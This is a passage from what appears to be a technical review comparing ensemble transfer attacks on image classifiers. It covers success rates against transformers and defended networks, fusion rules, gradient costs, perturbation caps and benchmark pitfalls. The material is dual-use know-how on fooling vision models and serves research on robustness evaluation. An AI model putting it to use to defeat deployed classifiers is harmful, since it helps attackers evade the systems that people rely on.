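The convolutional column gives almost no evidence about transfer, because those networks are the surrogates for the first five attacks. The review's observation that ensemble attacks do consistently well on convolutional networks therefore applies mostly to networks the attacker already has. The review's caption lists the same four surrogates for every attack, but the ghost networks attack fooled ResNet-50 on 99.3% of images and Inception v3 on only 51.6%, so it almost certainly used variations on ResNet-50 alone. A fairer baseline for ghost networks is MI-FGSM on a single ResNet-50, which averaged 22.8% on the transformers and 31.5% on the defences.

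Going from one ResNet-50 to four networks with plain averaging raised the attack success rate by 31.6 points on transformers and 18.9 on defences. None of the four more elaborate ways of combining the same networks beat plain averaging by more than one point on either group. With 1,000 images, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 points for a single victim model, so one-point differences are too small to interpret.

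Across all 13 columns of Wang and colleagues' table, plain averaging scores 66.8%, ahead of SVRE (66.2%), SMER (65.3%) and CWA (59.7%). Only AdaEA scores higher, at 67.1%, and its lead comes entirely from the HGD and NRP columns. Wang and colleagues nonetheless conclude that equal weights are suboptimal and that all four methods outperform plain ensembles.

The table cites Liu and colleagues for its baseline, and the review describes their method as averaging probabilities. If the baseline did average probabilities, three of the four newer methods did worse than an approach that had itself lost to averaging logits in the untargeted comparisons by Dong and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues. The review has no separate rows for logits, probabilities and losses, so its results can't confirm or refute that earlier ranking.

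### Why the published gains disappeared

This is partly because the review tests these methods where they have little to correct. Its four surrogates are all of one kind, whereas AdaEA and SMER made their largest gains with ensembles that mixed convolutional networks and transformers. Even in its own test with three convolutional surrogates, AdaEA gained under three points on transformers. SVRE's published gains were on unseen convolutional networks and on defences, but the review doesn't test the fused attacks on unseen convolutional networks. Tang and colleagues had already found that SVRE with MI-FGSM did worse than the plain ensemble on transformers.

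The review used no adversarially trained surrogates, which CWA needed for its largest gains. It also states a common step of 1.6, and CWA's success dropped sharply when Chen and colleagues reduced the step below about 2.55. CWA fooled ResNet-50, one of its own surrogates, on only 87.1% of images, while fooling the other three on at least 99.9%. CWA updates the image on one surrogate at a time with long inner steps, so if ResNet-50 came first, as it does in the table, the updates on later surrogates may have undone the progress on it.

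An attacker with four ordinary convolutional networks should therefore expect little from any of these methods. The review provides no evidence about mixed ensembles.

The defence averages also understate real differences. The adversarially trained network misclassified 41.6% to 48.6% of images under the eight ensemble attacks. It also misclassified 39.7% under I-FGSM from one ResNet-50, an attack that fooled the four transformers on only 12.3% of images on average. The network probably makes most of these errors on unaltered photographs too, since the success formula counts every wrong label. Randomised smoothing likewise has an error floor of about 26%.

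### Targeted attacks under the same protocol

For targeted attacks, Wang and colleagues raised the number of steps to 300. SASD-WS, which is designed for this task, retrains the surrogate to have a flatter loss surface and rescales its weights to approximate an ensemble of pruned networks. The success rates in percent are:

| Attack | Four convolutional networks | Four transformers | Five defences |
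|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 84.7 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| AdaEA | 25.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| SVRE | 22.3 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| MBA | 76.6 | 40.7 | 11.5 |
| SASD-WS | 79.6 | 38.0 | 15.6 |

Plain averaging produced the target label for about 99% of images on each of three surrogates, but for only 40.4% on the fourth, VGG-16. AdaEA succeeded on 78.2% of images for Inception v3 but 0.5% for VGG-16, which suggests that its weights concentrated on one network. AdaEA and SVRE both failed on most of their own surrogates, and their poor transfer reflects that failure. Both were designed and tuned mainly for short untargeted attacks, and the review does not describe how it adapted them.

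The methods that altered the surrogate transferred far better. L2T, which attacks a single ResNet-50 and learns which image transformations to apply at each step, also transferred far better. It reached 73.7% on the same transformers, well above every ensemble attack in the targeted table.

### BlackboxBench as an earlier test

Zheng and colleagues attacked a more varied set of models: ResNet-50, VGG-19, Inception v3, DenseNet-121 and the transformer ViT-B/16. They capped the perturbation at 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, a little under 8 on the 0–255 scale. They ran averaged logits, averaged losses, a serial attack, CWA and AdaEA. They chart the scores without discussing which fusion method did best, but give figures for two of the methods combined with another attack.

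SIA, which applies a different random transformation to each block of the image before computing the gradient, was the strongest untargeted attack in the benchmark. Zheng and colleagues tested 98 pairs of attacks, and the best two both combined SIA with an ensemble of separately trained networks. SIA succeeded on 78.5% of images with averaged logits and on 77.1% with CWA. CWA did worse than a plain average in both benchmarks, by 1.4 points here and 7.1 points in the review's published averages.

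These averages cover 17 victims, five of which are the surrogates. If SIA with averaged logits fooled all five every time, its rate on the other 12 would be about 70%. Including the surrogates also favors ensembles in comparisons with single-surrogate attacks, whose averages include only one surrogate. Pairs that include SIA averaged 75.1%, and part of the ensembles' lead over them may come from this difference.

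Ghost networks are also among the weaker ways to get many models from one across the benchmarks. Results differ on whether models derived from one network can beat an ensemble of separately trained networks. In the review, MBA beat every fusion method. In BlackboxBench, SIA worked better with separately trained networks than with LGV or a Bayesian attack like MBA. Zheng and colleagues suggest that heavily transformed images suit well-trained networks better than networks sampled around one set of weights. The review did not combine its ensemble attacks with image transformations, so the two results can both be right.

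They also warn that AdaEA's two settings depend strongly on the surrogates. By the calculation given earlier, the filter would never remove a pixel with five surrogates and the published threshold of −0.3. A benchmark that copied that threshold would therefore test AdaEA without the filter, which is the more effective of its two parts.

The choice of images seems to matter less than the choice of networks. Zheng and colleagues drew five random sets of 1,000 images, with one image per class in each set, and found that average success rates varied little and the methods ranked consistently.

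### Steps and gradients

Neither benchmark reports how many gradients each method computes per image. Wang and colleagues recommend that future papers report the amount of computation, but their own tables don't include it. By the counts given earlier, ten iterations with four surrogates take 40 gradients for plain averaging, 80 for AdaEA and CWA, 160 for SMER and 360 for SVRE. SVRE matched plain averaging on transformers but needed nine times as many gradients.

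In the review, adding three downloaded networks helped more than computing about 20 extra gradients per step on a single network. Plain averaging of four networks, with four gradients per step, reached 54.4% on the transformers and 50.4% on the defences. Variance tuning, with about 21 gradients per step on one ResNet-50, reached 46.7% and 40.8%.

Giving every method the same number of gradients is difficult because a method may not benefit from more steps. Zheng and colleagues varied the number of steps from 10 to 400 at a fixed step size. Most attacks improved up to about 50 steps and then levelled off, but MI-FGSM, several related attacks and CWA did best at 10 steps and got worse beyond that. A ten-step protocol therefore suits momentum attacks better than it suits many of their rivals, which do better with 50 steps.

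They attribute the weaker results of 50-step attacks to excessive accumulation of past gradients. With a decay factor of 1, the newest gradient makes up about a tenth of the running sum at step 10 and a fiftieth at step 50, so the update direction hardly responds to the image's new position. Using smaller steps, or periodically resetting the momentum for CWA, brought 50-step attacks close to or above the ten-step results.

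This weakens Xiong and colleagues' equal-gradient check for SVRE, which gave the plain ensemble extra momentum steps. A stronger control would also have reduced the step size.

### Baselines, weights and saved files

Many attacks look good because their inventors compared them with weak alternatives. Among the review's gradient-based attacks, all crafted on one ResNet-50, variance tuning with momentum averages 52.7%. The table lists 21 attacks after it, and 10 of them score lower. Wang and colleagues cite two of these, AI-FGTM at 36.3% and AdaMSI-FGM at 39.9%, as signs of unfair comparison. They found unfair comparisons elsewhere too, such as in papers that compare image transformation attacks with gradient-based ones, which are usually weaker.

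Some of the 10 use about one gradient per step, so they can still be useful despite losing to an older attack that uses 21. But a paper can't claim the best transfer without comparing against that older attack.

Old network weights can also distort the results. The software library torchvision now distributes ResNets trained with stronger data augmentation, which Wang and colleagues describe as more robust and recommend for evaluation. An attack tested only on the older weights may do worse on the networks that developers download today. New surrogate weights could also change the fusion results, because the size of a network's gradients and the confidence of its outputs affect its influence on the average. The review does not measure either effect.

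Some papers test images as floating-point numbers without saving them. After ten steps of 1.6, a pixel that started at a whole number may have moved by 3.2 or 6.4, which an 8-bit file can't store, so saving the image rounds the pixel by up to 0.4. That is small beside a cap of 16, but with a cap of 4 and steps of 0.4, the rounding error can still reach 0.4, a tenth of the cap. JPEG compression changes the image further. Wang and colleagues recommend saving the images as PNG or JPG before testing them.

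### Changing the surrogates instead of the fusion rule

The success of MBA suggests that the networks matter more than the rule that combines them. *ViT-EnsembleAttack* makes three altered copies of each of four transformers: ViT-B/16, PiT-B, Visformer-S and a version of DeiT-B. The first copy randomly switches off some attention heads, the parallel units that relate parts of the image to one another. The second multiplies the attention scores by random factors, and the third mixes a layer's features with a shuffled copy of those features.

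An automated search sets the amount of randomness in each copy. It crafts images on the altered copy and measures how often they fool the other three original surrogates, using photographs separate from the test set. The search favors transfer between surrogates, as AdaEA's score does, but it runs only once per copy, before the attack starts.

The reported gain is 15.3 points over the best earlier attack, measured on convolutional victims. Not all of this comes from altering the networks, because the method also enlarges the step size and reweights the losses. With $L_i$ the loss of surrogate $i$, the weights are

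$$w_i = \frac{(L_{\max}/L_i)^b}{\sum_j (L_{\max}/L_j)^b}.$$

Surrogates that the attack has fooled least get the most weight. If the losses are 4, 2, 1 and 1 and $b = 1$, the weights are 0.09, 0.18, 0.36 and 0.36. When $b = 1$, the weighted gradient is proportional to $\sum_i \nabla L_i / L_i$, which is the gradient of $\sum_i \log L_i$, so the attack raises the product of the losses instead of their sum. Averaging the losses equally tends to keep raising the loss of a surrogate that is already wrong, and this weighting corrects that. With equal weights, the attack fooled Visformer-S almost every time but fooled ViT-B/16 and DeiT-B on less than 80% of images.

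At each step, the method computes a gradient for three copies of four surrogates and repeats this several times with new random changes. Each repetition takes 12 gradients, compared with four for plain averaging. The 2026 review does not rank the method.

Its results for other attacks support the same conclusion, though. DRA, which fine-tunes one ResNet-50 so that its gradients better match the distribution of the data, averaged 82.0% on the transformers and 82.3% on the defences. OPS, which also uses one ResNet-50 and combines random image transformations with random perturbations, reached 94.8% on the transformers and 82.0% on the defences. Both beat every ensemble attack in the first table by wide margins. Wang and colleagues caution against comparing categories directly, because an attacker can combine the methods. An ensemble of fine-tuned networks might do better still.

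### How permissive is the usual test?

Both benchmarks mostly measure untargeted attacks with a fairly large cap. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue that this setting overstates transfer, because a change of 16 may damage the picture enough to cause errors in many classifiers even if they share no specific weakness. They used the 2026 review's published code to run several of its attacks, crafting images on ResNet-50 and testing them on the convolutional network ConvNeXt-B and the transformers ViT-B and Swin-B. Every classifier had labelled all 500 original photographs correctly. The table gives average success rates on the three victims in percent. MEF is the attack from the earlier study of maximin expected flatness.

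| Attack | Untargeted, cap 16 | Untargeted, cap 4 | Targeted, cap 16 | Targeted, cap 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPS | 71.9 | 14.3 | 11.7 | 0.3 |
| MEF | 49.4 | 8.6 | 1.6 | 0.0 |
| PGD | 6.2 | 2.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The success rate falls from 71.9% to 14.3% under a smaller cap on pixel changes, so it depends heavily on the cap. The drop doesn't prove that the successes at 16 came from general damage to the image, because a smaller cap makes any attack harder. PGD also changes pixels by up to 16 but succeeds on only 6.2% of images, so changes of that size aren't enough by themselves. Testing random noise of the same size would have shown more directly whether general damage explains the successes.

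Their result on surrogates matters more for ensembles. PGD crafted on an adversarially trained Swin-B averaged 78.5% against four ordinary classifiers, compared with 6.2% when crafted on the ordinary ResNet-50. With only the surrogate changed, PGD, the simplest attack, beat the best attack crafted on ResNet-50. Between adversarially trained classifiers at a cap of 4, the more elaborate OPS did little better than PGD, averaging 5.9% against 5.8%. Their protocol allows only one surrogate, so they did not test ensemble attacks or how the fusion methods would rank at a smaller cap.

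Six attacks appear both in this paper and in the review, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and the same cap of 16. Averaged over ViT and Swin, all six had success rates 11 to 40 points lower in this paper. OPS fell from 93.5% to 66.1% and MEF from 78.4% to 38.8%. The order stayed similar, except that MEF dropped from second place to fourth. The two teams may have used different versions of the victims. This paper also excluded photographs that a classifier already got wrong, and its listed step size for classifiers is a quarter of the cap, compared with a tenth in the review. Success rates from different papers are therefore hard to compare even when the teams run the same code, and the order of the attacks is more reliable than the numbers.

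### The choices side by side

Gains in the table below are in percentage points over plain averaging unless stated otherwise. The reported gains come from individual papers that tested different victim models, so they are not comparable. The third column gives the margins on transformers and on defences from the 2026 review. The last column gives the number of gradients computed per iteration with four surrogates.

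| Choice | Reported gain | Gain under a shared protocol (transformers / defences) | Gradients per iteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several surrogates instead of one | +18 to +34 with three surrogates, on Inception v3 | +31.6 / +18.9 | 4 instead of 1 |
| Averaging logits instead of losses | +6.2 and +9.9 untargeted; level or behind in a targeted test | No ranking stated | 4 |
| Serial attack instead of averaged logits | +2.9 | No ranking stated | 1, or 4 if every surrogate has a turn |
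| Redrawing four surrogates from 20 at each step | +15.8 | Not tested | 4 |
| SVRE | +7 to +10 with MI-FGSM | −0.2 / −1.2 | 36 |
| AdaEA | +3.0 on ImageNet, +18.5 on CIFAR-10 | −0.3 / +1.0 | 8, plus 16 forward passes |
| SMER | +18.1 on adversarially trained networks | +0.9 / −1.7 | 16 |
| CWA | +14.0 on ordinary networks, +37.9 on adversarially trained ones | −14.7 / −4.4 | 8 |
| Min-max weights | +2 to +15 on their own surrogates | Not tested | 4 |
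| Gradient alignment | +1.3 with averaged logits | Not tested | 4 |
| HEAT | +23 on convolutional networks, +28 on transformers | Not tested | At least 8 |
| NAMEA | +17 on convolutional networks, +19 on transformers, with MI-FGSM | Not tested | 32 |
| Altering the surrogates | +15.3 over the best earlier attack, on convolutional networks (*ViT-EnsembleAttack*) | +16.6 / +6.2 (MBA) | 12 per repetition for *ViT-EnsembleAttack*; MBA also needs a fine-tuning run |
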